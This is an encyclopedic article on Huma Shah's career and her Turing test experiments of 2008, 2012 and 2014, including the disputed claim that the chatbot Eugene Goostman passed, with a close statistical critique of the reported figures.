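# Huma Shah: Career and Research on the Turing Test

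## Who is Huma Shah, and how did she come to run Turing tests?

Huma Shah is an artificial intelligence researcher at Coventry University in England. Much of her work concerns the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a person question hidden parties by text and try to tell the machine from the human. Philosophers have argued over the idea since 1950. Shah and the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick staged the test with judges, hidden humans and chatbots in 2008, 2012 and 2014. She is known outside the field mainly for the 2014 event at the Royal Society in London, which led to a disputed announcement that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test.

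### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game because he wanted to avoid defining "machine" and "think". An interrogator in a separate room sends questions to a man and a woman, preferably by teleprinter so that their voices don't identify them, and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

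Modern Turing tests usually leave out the contest between man and woman. In the three-party form, a judge questions two hidden parties in parallel and decides which is the human and which is the machine. Shah, Warwick and colleagues call this the simultaneous comparison test in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*. In the two-party form, the viva voce test, the judge questions one hidden party and decides whether it is human or machine.

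The name "viva voce" comes from Turing's paper, though the paper describes the format less clearly. In reply to the objection that a machine could write a sonnet without understanding it, Turing wrote that examiners already play the game with one player left out, in an oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it by rote. Shah's doctoral thesis treats this as the second of two practical tests that Turing had in mind. That reading is reasonable, but an examiner testing for understanding has a slightly different task from a judge who must decide whether they are talking to a human or a machine.

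Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that, with five minutes to ask questions, an average interrogator would identify the hidden parties correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. A judge who could not tell human from machine at all, and had to pick one, would be wrong half the time, so a machine could meet Turing's figure even if most judges identified it correctly.

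In *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (2010), Shah and Warwick described deceiving 30 per cent of a panel of judges as Turing's criterion. Their later book, *Turing's Imitation Game* (2016), more cautiously calls the figure "one interpretation" of what Turing wrote. The later wording fits Turing's text better, since he offered the number as a forecast rather than a pass mark.

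### From Surrey to Reading

When Shah became interested in the Turing test, the nearest thing to a regular one was the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest founded by the American Hugh Loebner and first run in 1991. Each year the most human-like program won a bronze award. IOL's *UK university holds AI test* describes the two higher awards, which no program ever won: silver for fooling at least half the judges in a longer test, and gold for a machine that could also process sound and images. The rules kept changing. Until 1995 judges had to keep to one topic per contestant. Until 2003 they questioned the hidden parties one at a time, and from 2004 in pairs, for anything from five minutes to more than twenty.

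Shah first saw the contest in 2003, at the University of Surrey. She recalled feeling there that "tweaking that format could produce some interesting data", in a post on the blog that also carries her essay *Humane Humanoids vs. Mercantile Homo Sapiens* (2017).

Shah began by reusing data from the Surrey contest. In 2005, she and Odette Henry, a colleague at the University of Westminster's School of Computer Science, published a pilot study of the contest's transcripts. Nine judges had each chatted for five minutes with eight programs and two hidden humans, scoring each one on a scale where 1 meant "definitely a machine" and 4 "probably a human". Both humans had higher average scores than the winning program, Jabberwock, but neither averaged a 4.

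Shah and Henry's paper *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* used two terms that run through all of Shah's later work. In Shah's experiments, the Eliza effect, named after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, occurs when a judge mistakes a machine for a human. Shah and Henry took the term from the sociologist Sherry Turkle and defined it more loosely, as crediting a computer's replies with more intelligence than they have. The confederate effect occurs when a judge mistakes a hidden human, called a "confederate" in the Loebner Prize, for a machine. This happened at the first Loebner contest in 1991, when a woman answering questions about Shakespeare seemed to know too much to be a person. In an earlier, unpublished comparison with a chatbot called Mabel, Shah's own side of the conversation had also come across as machine-like.

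For the pilot study, 99 people each read one of four Surrey transcripts and judged which speakers were human. The readers were 46 children aged 8 to 12 and 53 undergraduates aged 18 to 35.

| Hidden party | Judge's verdict in 2003 | Readers who called it a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Male hidden human, with Judge 2 | Probably a machine | 19 of 31 |
| Same man, with Judge 4 | Definitely a machine | 4 of 25 |
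| Female hidden human, with Judge 7 | Definitely a machine | 10 of 19 |
| Jabberwock, with Judge 4 | Probably a human | 21 of 24 |

All twelve children who read the Jabberwock transcript spotted the program. More strangely, the second row shows that 19 of the 25 readers thought the judge was a machine, while only four thought the man was. One of those four was a child who thought the man sounded "really intelligent".

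These figures cannot show how common either mistake is, because Shah and Henry chose the four conversations because the original judges had gone wrong. The readers also could not ask their own questions, and they had just discussed the film *I, Robot* with the researcher, which may have put machines in their minds. Their judgments depended heavily on which conversation they read. The same man looked like a machine to most readers of one transcript but to very few readers of another.

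In 2005 Shah was a judge in the Chatterbox Challenge, a web-based competition with more than a hundred entries. She reported in *Chatterbox Challenge 2005* that programs could keep a long conversation going, though very few gave any illusion of understanding it. That year she also began talking to Loebner about organising his next London contest.

That contest took place at University College London on 17 September 2006. Shah ran it with Tim Child, chief executive of Televirtual, who found the venue. In *Loebner 2007 news* and the posts published with it, Shah (2006) described more than 18 months of planning, late equipment and a toe she hurt while helping to set up the computers. Kevin Warwick was one of the judges.

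Two years later she and Warwick brought the prize to the University of Reading. In *2008 Loebner Prize*, Shah (2009) explained that they thought programs were not ready for the contest's twenty-minute paired conversations, so they proposed five minutes, the length in Turing's prediction. She also defended using ordinary people as judges, which an academic had opposed because they were untrained. She criticized scholars who complained that chatbots made no progress, writing that any criticism "rests solely with academia that pontificates over Turing's writings" and does nothing to help anyone build a better machine.

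By 2010 Shah was growing frustrated with the Loebner Prize. In a paper that year, she and Warwick complained that its format changed from year to year, that four judges were too few, and that the sponsor paid nothing towards the cost of running it. They wanted a serious funder like the American defence agency DARPA, which had held a race for driverless vehicles in 2007. Shah still helped find hosts for the 2009 and 2010 contests before, as she later put it, going her own way with her own events.

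Shah also used material from the Reading contest in her doctorate. Her thesis, *Deception-detection and machine intelligence in practical Turing tests* (Shah, 2010), reported three experiments with more than 400 human participants and 13 machines. These included 60 simultaneous comparison tests, in which the machines' deception rate was 8.33 per cent. The abstract dates the thesis to sixty years to the month after Turing's paper, which would be October 2010. Reading awarded the degree on 1 July 2011.

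### The partnership with Kevin Warwick

Warwick was Professor of Cybernetics at Reading and already well known in Britain. He had given the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures in 2000, and Coventry University (2013) described him as best known for having a device implanted in his left arm to connect his nervous system to a computer. By Shah's account, he was the only person to have judged the Loebner Prize twice. Judges questioned the hidden parties one at a time in 2001 and in pairs in 2006, so he could compare the two formats as well as the programs.

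The 2006 contest at UCL is the first event where Shah and Warwick clearly both worked. In 2007 they gave a presentation on the prize at ECAP, a European conference on computing and philosophy, where they reported that the highest score any judge gave a program had dropped from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006. They attributed the drop to the change of format, saying that programs that had sometimes passed for human when judged alone did worse when judged beside a real person. The 2008 contest followed, and Warwick supervised Shah's thesis.

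Cambridge University Press' *Huma Shah*, an author profile, credits her with designing all three public experiments and co-ordinating those of 2012 and 2014. Author profiles usually rest on what the author supplies, so this may be close to her own account, but Warwick's profile does not contradict it. Cambridge University Press' *Kevin Warwick* lists him as co-organiser in 2008, 2012 and 2014 and as a hidden human in 2012. The University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008) name a team of four: Shah, Warwick and their Reading colleagues Ian Bland and Chris Chapman, who also co-wrote some of the later papers.

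Warwick was more senior than Shah and received most of the public attention. Times Higher Education's *Campus close-up* (2014) mentioned the scrutiny that followed the Royal Society event and attributed the claim that a program had passed the Turing test only to him. Shah's statements about that claim differ from his in places.

### Coventry

After her doctorate, Shah worked on RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on the regulation of robotics. Warwick left Reading to become Deputy Vice-Chancellor for Research at Coventry University on 1 April 2014. Shah joined Coventry that June, the month of the Royal Society tests.

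She started there as a research fellow. In *Huma Shah*, an October 2016 profile for school pupils, she listed a first-class BSc from Westminster and a PhD in cybernetics from Reading, and named Warwick as her line manager. She was on a fixed-term contract, and the first of her three wishes was job security. She mostly worked on research proposals and papers and organised conferences. She was not teaching that term but had earlier led modules on AI degrees and written laboratory exercises for them.

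She is now Assistant Professor Education in Coventry's School of Science, according to the university's catalogue entry for Warwick and Shah's *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*. She has supervised one completed doctorate, Matthew Tart's, on forensic inference from telecommunication records, in 2023. She has reviewed for the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* since 2016 and, more recently, for the *International Journal of Social Robotics* and *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, and has been an expert reviewer for the EU since 2017. From 2020 to 2023 much of her research was for CSI-COP, an EU-funded project on online privacy. Her later publications are largely about that project and citizen science, but she has continued to do some work on chatbots. In 2023 she wrote a chapter on gendered robots with Fred Roberts, who built Elbot, the winner of the 2008 contest.

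### The book

Shah and Warwick gathered their experiments into a book, *Turing's Imitation Game: Conversations with the Unknown*, which Cambridge University Press published in September 2016. Shah described it as based on her thesis, but it also covers the 2012 and 2014 tests and the reaction to the 2014 test. It runs to about 200 pages, requires no mathematics, and is meant for readers from A-level upwards. Many of the conversations appear as transcripts, so that readers can try to identify the machine before learning the answer.

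The book also includes original historical material from Shah and Warwick's interviews with John Westcott and Giles Brindley, who had belonged with Turing to the Ratio Club, an informal group of British scientists interested in cybernetics. Westcott, who had supervised Warwick's doctorate, died before the book came out.

In *Into the Intro* (2016), Shah and Warwick wrote that Turing's imitation game gives insight into how humans communicate and into "our unconscious biases and prejudices, and even our gullibility". In Coventry University's *Talking to technology with the Turing Test* (2016), Shah said the experiments mattered because voice-activated programs such as Apple's Siri were becoming more common. Warwick called the test an important landmark in artificial intelligence and promised examples of machines that joke, lie and often fool their interrogators.

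## How did her 2008 and 2012 experiments work, and what did they find?

In her doctoral thesis, Shah called detecting deception the crux of Turing's game. A machine does well by giving satisfactory answers to questions on any subject for as long as the judge keeps asking, and the judge has to recognise that the answers come from a machine. Shah therefore measured machines by how often judges misidentified them. That rate depends on the judge and the hidden human as well as the program, and much of what she later found concerns the people.

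The thesis combined live tests with a method that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues used in 1972 to test a program that imitated a paranoid patient. They gave people transcripts of interviews and asked which patient was the program. In Shah's version, more than a third of readers misidentified a hidden party.

Shah finished her thesis in 2010, so its three experiments do not correspond to the three public events of 2008, 2012 and 2014. The experiments appear to be the two phases of the 2008 Loebner Prize, which had 13 entries, and a study in which people read transcripts from the second phase.

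### Reading, 2008

The first phase ran in June and July. More than a hundred judges aged 8 to 64, from as far apart as Australia and Belgium, questioned the 13 programs one at a time. Six programs scored at least 50 out of 100 for conversational ability and qualified for the final. Alice could not take part because there was no time to set it up, which left Elbot, Eugene Goostman, Brother Jerome, Jabberwacky and Ultra Hal.

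The final took place on Sunday 12 October 2008. Each of the 24 judges sat at a split screen and typed to two hidden parties simultaneously for five minutes, on any topic. The judge then decided what each party was, scored any machine from 0 to 100, and guessed the sex, age and first language of any human. Each judge did this four times, for a total of 96 tests. According to *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), these were the first Turing tests in which school pupils could take part as judges and hidden humans.

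Sixty of the tests paired a machine with a human, 12 for each machine. Another 24 paired two humans, and the remaining 12 paired two machines. The judges did not know about these control pairs. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, explained that the controls would catch judges who labelled every pair as one human and one machine. The idea goes back to a 1952 BBC broadcast, in which Turing suggested that a jury should sometimes face a real man so that it could not answer "machine" without thinking. The machine-machine pairs filled the places Alice had left, and the organisers used Elbot and Eugene for them because those two had done best in the first phase.

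Shah and Warwick defended the five-minute limit with psychological research on first impressions. *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* (2016) cites a study in which people judged a stranger's character after seeing their face for a tenth of a second. In another study it cites, students distinguished true confessions from false ones better after 15-second clips than after 60-second clips. Neither study used typed conversation, and the second came out in 2009, after the contest, so it can only support the choice in hindsight.

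The thesis's deception rate of 8.33 per cent comes from the 60 machine-human tests, in which machines deceived judges five times. Elbot achieved three of those deceptions in its 12 tests and won the bronze award. In *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* (2010), Shah and Warwick reported that no machine had reached Turing's 30 per cent, but they saw considerable improvement since Eliza because programs could now recall and share information. Scott Jensen, a first-phase judge, had tested recall by telling each of the 11 web-based programs that his car was red and asking what colour it was. In a comment on Shah's blog, he wrote that three answered correctly and only Eugene still answered correctly when he asked again later.

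One more mistaken judge would have put Elbot at four out of 12, above Turing's figure. When a *Guardian* journalist pointed out that 12 tests per machine was a small sample, Shah replied that it was more than the nine in the 2003 Loebner Prize at Surrey and three times the four in each contest from 2004 to 2007. That comparison is fair, but Elbot's three out of 12 is still compatible with a true deception rate between about 5 and 57 per cent. In a comment under the same post, Shah guessed that a program might reach 30 per cent in four or five years if the rules stayed the same.

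### How many judges did Eugene Goostman fool?

Three days after the final, Shah wrote in a post that Eugene had come second by convincing one judge, a journalist from *The Times*. This fits the total of five: three for Elbot, one for Eugene and one for another machine. The post was later republished as *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* (2009).

Two other accounts conflict with this. Shah's event blog, in *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014), credited Eugene with convincing 25 per cent of the judges at Reading. If that means three of its 12 tests against humans, Eugene and Elbot alone would account for six deceptions. ITPro's *Boffins near to perfecting human/robot communication* reported that every machine had fooled at least one person, which would require seven deceptions.

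The blog may have mistakenly credited Eugene with Elbot's score, or it may have counted the machine-machine pairs, where Eugene had further chances to pass as human. On the evidence from the time, Eugene's score against humans was one in 12, or 8.33 per cent.

The five deceptions were also not independent. By Shah's account, two of them came from one judge, the *Times* journalist, who took both Elbot and Eugene for human when comparing each with the same hidden human, a woman who was not a native speaker of English.

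### The dispute with Luciano Floridi

The judges at Reading included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and two colleagues, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Matteo Turilli. On his blog, The Philosophy of Information (2008), Floridi called the event "perfectly organised", though interviews and a parallel symposium had cut into his time for testing. The three then published a much harsher evaluation, *Still an Impossible Challenge for All Machines and Some Judges* (2009).

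Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli argued that a couple of good questions were usually enough to expose a machine. Floridi had asked, "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" One hidden participant, who turned out to be Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, pointed out that the test did not allow handshakes. The chatbot Jabberwacky replied, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe."

In their view, machines had fooled some judges only because those judges wasted their questions. A judge learns nothing by asking "are you a computer?", since a human and a machine can give the same answer. The answer to a good question helps the judge tell human from machine, and a program should be able to give it only by understanding the question. They saw no reason to leave the testing of intelligence to untrained people, when nobody would test a nuclear power station that way. They also called the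 control pairs a confusing departure from Turing's test. They had discovered these pairs only because Turilli became convinced, correctly, that both of his hidden parties were machines.

The University of Reading's transcript of Floridi's conversation supports the article's general point but not every detail. The article describes Jabberwacky failing a question about how many CDs fit in a jewellery box, but Floridi put that question only to Hodges. He asked Jabberwacky how to hang a painting, given a pair of shoes and a toothbrush, and it answered, "If I could, I wouldn't." When he asked what was wrong with a sentence about the four capitals of the UK, it replied that the fourth Gospel was the best.

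In *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* (2010), Shah and Warwick replied that the three philosophers were worse judges than they thought. The philosophers had taken part in only nine of the 96 tests, and had several times mistaken a machine for a human or a human for a machine without realising it. Shah and Warwick put the philosophers' rate of correct identification at under 56 per cent, which matches five tests out of nine, or ten hidden parties out of 18. They attributed the low score to a style of questioning that relied on "power over solidarity", roughly cross-examining the hidden party instead of chatting as an equal. Shah had already quoted this conclusion in *Practical Turing Tests* (2009).

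If the count is right, it refutes the philosophers' claim that their first question was almost always enough. It does not show that hard questions caused the mistakes. Shah and Warwick would have needed to compare these judges with others who chatted to the same hidden parties, and nine tests are too few. The *Times* journalist's test slightly supports Floridi, because the journalist opened by asking both parties whether they were the human or the computer and then misidentified both.

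Shah had good reason to recruit ordinary people to check Turing's prediction, which was about an "average interrogator". Floridi and his colleagues instead wanted to know whether a machine understood anything, which a skilled questioner is better placed to find out.

### Bletchley Park, 2012

The next experiment was at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker, on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of his birth. Shah and Warwick's earlier evidence that machines did worse beside a human came from Loebner contests in different years, with different judges and programs. At Bletchley they ran both forms of the test on the same day, with the same 30 judges, five machines and 25 hidden humans.

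The judges sat in the Billiard Room, where the public could watch, and the hidden humans and machines were in the Ballroom. There were five sessions of six rounds, with six judges working at once. In each round, two judges compared a machine with a human, and one questioned a machine alone. The other three ran control tests with two humans, two machines, or a human alone. In total, 30 judges did six tests each, making 180, although The Aperiodical's *Turing centenary Turing Test results* gave the total as 150.

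After five minutes the software cut the connection, and the judge filled in a score sheet, which now included an "unsure" option. The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves and not to help the machines by sounding like one. They quoted the chatbot Chip Vivant as an example of what to avoid: "I can't deal with that syntactic variant yet."

Eugene was the top scorer, with 29 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy "Eugene Goostman" Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012). Shah's event blog later gave the figure as 29.17 per cent of the judges, but no whole number out of 30 judges gives that percentage, while seven out of 24 does. If the organisers shared the tests out evenly, each machine had 12 simultaneous comparison tests beside a human and 12 beside another machine, so the figure probably includes the control pairs. Counted the same way, Eugene's 25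 per cent at Reading would be six out of 24, with five of the six in tests beside another machine.

### Was the simultaneous test harder for machines?

Shah and colleagues described the simultaneous test as almost twice as difficult for a machine as the viva voce test. They reported that judges misclassified machines in 23.33 per cent of viva voce tests and 13.33 per cent of simultaneous tests. The viva voce figure includes two tests in which the judge was unsure.

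| | Viva voce | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a machine (simultaneous: beside a human) | 30 | 60 |
| Judge called the machine human | 5 (16.67%) | 8 (13.33%) |
| Judge was unsure | 2 | 0 |
| Both together | 7 (23.33%) | 8 (13.33%) |

The paper uses the higher figure as a deception rate, but that figure includes two tests in which the judge was unsure rather than deceived. Those tests could arguably count as errors, because the judge failed to spot the machine. Without them, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to just over three.

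Neither gap is statistically significant. If the format made no difference, the probability of a result at least this uneven would be about 0.75 for the deceptions alone and about 0.24 with the unsure scores added, based on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05. These figures also treat the Turing tests as independent, although each judge took part in several. An experiment would need about 1,800 tests of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 16.67 and 13.33 per cent.

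Shah and colleagues gave only basic statistics because they thought the conversations were more informative. They also noted that Turing had dismissed statistical surveys, but he was dismissing the use of a Gallup poll to settle what the word "think" means, which has little to do with how to compare two error rates.

A machine had the judge's full attention for five minutes in a viva voce test, but shared that time with a human in a simultaneous one. Shah and colleagues therefore asked whether simultaneous tests should last twice as long, or allow a fixed number of questions instead.

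They attributed the result to the judge being able to compare two answers to the same question. This is plausible, but some judges hardly compared the answers. One exchanged seven messages with the machine and only three with the human, and decided that both were human. The machine had told her that it could see only the numerical values of colours, and then a joke about a robot visiting the doctor. In four of the eight simultaneous deceptions, the judge called both parties human, and in the other four the judge took the machine for the human and the human for the machine.

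### People who seemed like machines

In one of those double errors, the hidden human told the judge about going to see *Avengers Assemble* and preferring the train to a bicycle. The machine, playing Eugene's usual character, said it was tone-deaf but that its guinea pig squealed Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" every morning. The judge thought the machine was the human.

Another machine also convinced its judge that it was human, though it was not lively. It answered almost everything with "yes" or "no". When the judge asked whether it would rather spend its days on a beach or visiting historic places, it replied "No." It later said it came from Egypt.

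Warwick and Shah wrote further papers on the Bletchley conversations. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (2015) examines cases of the confederate effect and looks for the lines of questioning that misled judges. *Effects of lying in practical Turing tests* (2014) looks at true and false statements by both humans and machines, and at how the judges interpreted them. A machine that claims to have a childhood or a pet is lying, but Warwick and Shah wrote in an essay for BBVA OpenMind that nothing stopped the hidden humans from giving false information either, and that they received no payment or other incentive to behave in a particular way. A lie therefore did not prove that the speaker was a machine. Individual transcripts can show how a judge went wrong, but finding out whether lying helps in general would require comparing how often judges believed liars and truth-tellers across all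 the tests.

Judges also made assumptions about who they were talking to. In 12 of the 24 human-human tests at Reading, the judge mistook the sex of at least one person they had recognised as human. One judge took a woman studying cybernetics for a teenage boy. Shah and Warwick described these results as judges getting people's sex wrong half the time, but half is the share of pairs with at least one mistake. Each pair contained two people, so as few as a quarter of the people could have been misjudged.

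Judges could also mistake a person for a machine because they expected everyone to know what they knew. At Reading in 2008, the *Times* journalist asked the hidden woman, but not Eugene, about Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for US vice-president. She said she didn't know who that was. He asked how she could possibly not know, and judged her to be a machine.

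## Did a machine pass the Turing test at the Royal Society in 2014?

Shah and Warwick held their third public experiment at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, ending on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Warwick then announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because a third of the judges had failed to identify it as a machine. In the results he and Shah later published, only a fifth of the judges thought it was human.

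### How the tests worked

Thirty judges and 30 hidden humans took part, along with the five machines from Bletchley Park: Eugene, Elbot, JFred, Ultra Hal and Cleverbot. The judges worked in six groups of five. Each judge did five simultaneous comparison tests of five minutes each, for a total of 150 tests, 30 per machine. Every judge questioned each machine once and never questioned the same human twice. John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham and a former head of the British AI society, was the independent adjudicator.

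There were no control pairs this time. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) wrote that they had told the judges each pair contained one human and one machine. The score sheet still let judges mark each party separately as human, machine or unsure, so a judge could call both parties human despite knowing that one was a machine.

Thirty different people gave the 30 verdicts on Eugene, an improvement on 2008, when one journalist accounted for two of the five deceptions. The judges included a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of AI, a member of the House of Lords and two actors. In *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, Warwick and Shah (2016) conceded that these well-educated judges were not really the "average interrogators" Turing had imagined. They also wrote that the screen cut off after five minutes, leaving judges to rely on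 first impressions, although in 2015 they had written that judges could reread both conversations before deciding.

The organisers asked the hidden humans to be themselves, as they had at Bletchley Park, but not to reveal who they were or give personal information. Unlike the woman in Turing's original game, some gave the judge very little help. When a judge asked one of them, "are you a computer?", he answered, "What do you think?"

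### The announcement

The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), published the day after the tests, reported that Eugene had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. It said that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations. Warwick was "proud to declare that Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time". He expected some people to reply that other programs had already passed, and answered that this event had more simultaneous tests than any before it, independent verification and no restrictions on what judges could ask.

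In 30 tests each, Eugene scored 33 per cent (equivalent to ten judges), Elbot 27 (eight), JFred 20 (six), Ultra Hal 13 (four) and Cleverbot 7 (two).

### How many judges thought Eugene was human?

Nobody outside the project could check the 33 per cent figure until 2015, when Warwick and Shah published the ten conversations behind it, with each judge's verdict. Six judges had called Eugene human, and the other four had marked it "unsure". Eugene had therefore convinced 20 per cent of the judges, not a third as the university had claimed.

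Warwick and Shah counted the unsure scores because Turing's prediction concerns an interrogator's chance of "making the right identification", and a judge who is unsure has not made one. They also considered a broader reading, from the philosopher Saul Traiger, under which a judge must identify both parties correctly. Three more judges had recognised Eugene as a machine but failed to recognise the human. Counting them would raise the score to 13 out of 30, or 43 per cent. Warwick and Shah preferred 33 per cent and called it the stricter figure.

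It is stricter than 43 per cent and a fair literal reading of Turing's phrase. But Turing's interrogator had to say which party was which and could not answer "unsure". The verdicts on both parties give some idea of what would have happened under that rule.

| Verdict on Eugene | Called the human "human" | Called the human "machine" | Unsure about the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
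| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

Only two judges took Eugene for the human and the human for the machine. A third was unsure about Eugene but called the human a machine, so would presumably have chosen Eugene as the human. Seven gave Eugene and the human the same verdict. If those seven had been forced to choose and had split evenly between the two, Eugene would have won six or seven of its 30 tests, or about 22 per cent. It would have exceeded 30 per cent only if all seven had chosen it.

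An unsure verdict can also mean very little. Warwick and Shah reported that no judge called Cleverbot human, so its 7 per cent came entirely from unsure scores. The Fellow of the Royal Society was unsure about Elbot even though it had told him that an "emotion-processor" controlled its moods.

Even if the unsure scores count, 30 judges are too few to show that Eugene's true rate was above Turing's figure of 30 per cent. A score of ten out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 53 per cent. Ten was the lowest score that would pass, because nine out of 30 is exactly 30 per cent. A program that judges failed to identify as a machine only a quarter of the time would score ten or more in about one experiment in five.

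Warwick and Shah saw a steady improvement in the best machine from 2008 to 2014. Excluding the unsure scores, however, Eugene's 20 per cent in 2014 was lower than Elbot's 25 per cent in 2008. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI systems, judged that the 2014 results were not significantly different from earlier Loebner Prize results. In *AI Evaluation* (2016), he called the publicity "preposterous".

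### How Eugene steered the conversation

One of the six judges who called Eugene human, an actress and writer, asked what it had eaten for breakfast. Eugene refused to answer "such a provocative question" and asked about her job. When she told it, Eugene offered to read her books if they weren't too tedious. She objected that this was rude, and Eugene told her to calm down and asked where she was from. She said Dorset and asked Eugene the same question, and it finally gave a direct answer, saying it was from Odessa, in Ukraine.

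Meanwhile the judge had asked the hidden woman for her worst memory. The woman asked her to explain the question, took more than a minute to type an answer about doing badly in her GCSEs, and added little when asked for more. The judge decided that the woman was a machine and that Eugene was a human whose first language was not English.

Warwick and Shah thought that Eugene did well by taking control of the conversation, and that the judge found it more interesting than the woman. Eugene used the same tactic in the other transcripts, asking where the judge came from in all ten and what the judge did for a living in seven. Warwick and Shah added that Eugene was often less successful when the judge stayed in charge, but they did not print those conversations. If Eugene also asked the 20 judges who caught it these stock questions, the questions may not explain its success.

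Some judges found such evasions easy to spot. Bennie Mols, a science writer who was one of the 30, wrote in Communications of the ACM that identifying one chatbot was a "piece of cake". When he asked it about the situation in Ukraine, it promised to get back to him the next day. It then mentioned its "makers" in a message too long for a person to have typed so quickly.

### A foreign teenager

Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, was one of the most prominent critics. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he objected that the designers had bent the rules by presenting the program as a 13-year-old Ukrainian, whose limited English and knowledge would not seem suspicious.

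The developers had chosen the character partly for that reason. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene's creator, said in the university's announcement that the character's age made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". According to *Hoopla Aside, Turing's Test Remains Unbeaten* (Glance, 2014), Veselov and his colleague Eugene Demchenko had noticed that judges forgave nonsense from chatbots that seemed young and poor English from those that seemed foreign.

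Warwick and Shah replied that a machine needs some sort of character to imitate a human, and that Eugene did not reveal its own in most of the ten conversations. The transcripts support the second point, since Eugene gave its age in only one conversation and said it was from Ukraine in only two.

But the character could help even when Eugene did not mention it. Four of the six judges who thought Eugene was human also thought it was not a native English speaker, though it had mentioned Ukraine to only one of them. These judges seem to have attributed mistakes such as "Where do you came from" to a foreigner rather than a faulty program. Turing's rules do not forbid this, but it made the test easier than imitating an adult native speaker would have been.

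### Five minutes

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber objected in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Turing had in mind an open-ended, wide-ranging conversation. Judges in 2014 had only five minutes to divide between two parties. In the ten published tests, they sent Eugene four to nine messages and the human three to six.

Warwick and Shah answered that Turing had specified five minutes. They accepted that a longer test might be a stronger one, and in 2016 they wrote that machines were a long way from keeping up human-like conversation for half an hour. Turing wrote "five minutes" in his prediction, but he set no time limit when he described the game. The organisers could fairly claim to have tested the prediction, but it is much harder to argue that five minutes is enough to show whether a machine can pass the test in general.

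Other people tried Eugene online. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes telling it that he was a theoretical computer scientist. It replied that it had a "nice Celeron-667" and played games on it. Warwick and Shah dismissed such trials because the online program might have little to do with the one in the experiment, and because what mattered was whether it fooled the judges on the day. They conceded that a jury of 12 computer scientists or other experts would probably not have been fooled 30 per cent of the time. Aaronson quoted Veselov as saying that the conditions had made the contest simpler and that there was "no scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

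### A prediction or a pass mark?

Shanahan's most serious objection was that Turing's 30 per cent was a forecast, not a pass mark. For Shanahan, a machine would pass if interrogators were wrong as often when a computer took part in the game as when a man and a woman played it. Shieber similarly wanted judges to do no better than chance, and pointed out that they had correctly identified Eugene almost 70 per cent of the time. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wrote in *Turing Testing and the Game of Life*, on the Impact of Social Science blog, that Turing had never "said, implied or intended" that fooling 30 per cent of people for five minutes would be enough.

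Warwick and Shah's best evidence comes from Turing's 1952 BBC broadcast, which both of their papers quote. Turing said that for a machine to pass, a "considerable portion" of a jury "must be taken in by the pretence". A considerable portion could be less than half, so Turing may not always have required judges to do no better than chance. But a judge who is unsure has not been taken in, so Eugene's score by this standard was six out of 30. Turing never said whether a fifth of a jury was a considerable portion.

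Shanahan added that even if 30 per cent were the pass mark, Eugene would not have been the first to reach it. In 1972 Parry, the program that imitated a paranoid patient, had fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists. Warwick's insistence on unrestricted conversation does rule out this example, because Parry only had to pass for a patient in a psychiatric interview.

### Where Shah stood

Two days after the announcement, Shah wrote that a third of the judges had scored Eugene as human. The 2015 report, which she co-authored, states that Eugene "became the first to pass the Turing test, as set out by Alan Turing". That December, in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah repeated that it had passed.

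Speaking on her own in October 2016, Shah gave a quite different answer when the publisher of *Turing's Imitation Game* asked her whether a machine had passed: "No, not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged." She said the 2014 experiment had at most met a "first challenge", which was for 30 per cent of a panel of judges to make a wrong identification. Even that depended on reading one statement of Turing's while ignoring what he wrote before and after it. Shanahan and Harnad had made a similar argument two years earlier.

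Two months later, in a tribute to Hugh Loebner, Shah wrote that she had many emails "making a plea not to use the 'unsure' score" in the 2014 tests. She did not say who had received them. She had also asked Loebner about the pass rate in his own 2014 contest. On 18 May, less than three weeks before the Royal Society event, he told her that a program had to fool half the judges.

Without the unsure option, Eugene would have reached ten only if all four unsure judges had called it human, so what Shah objected to may have decided the result. Her claim that the media backlash had proved her right is only partly true, because Shanahan, Shieber and Harnad objected to other things, and the announcement had not mentioned that any judges were unsure. Her plea is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 report, in which she and Warwick defended counting those scores.

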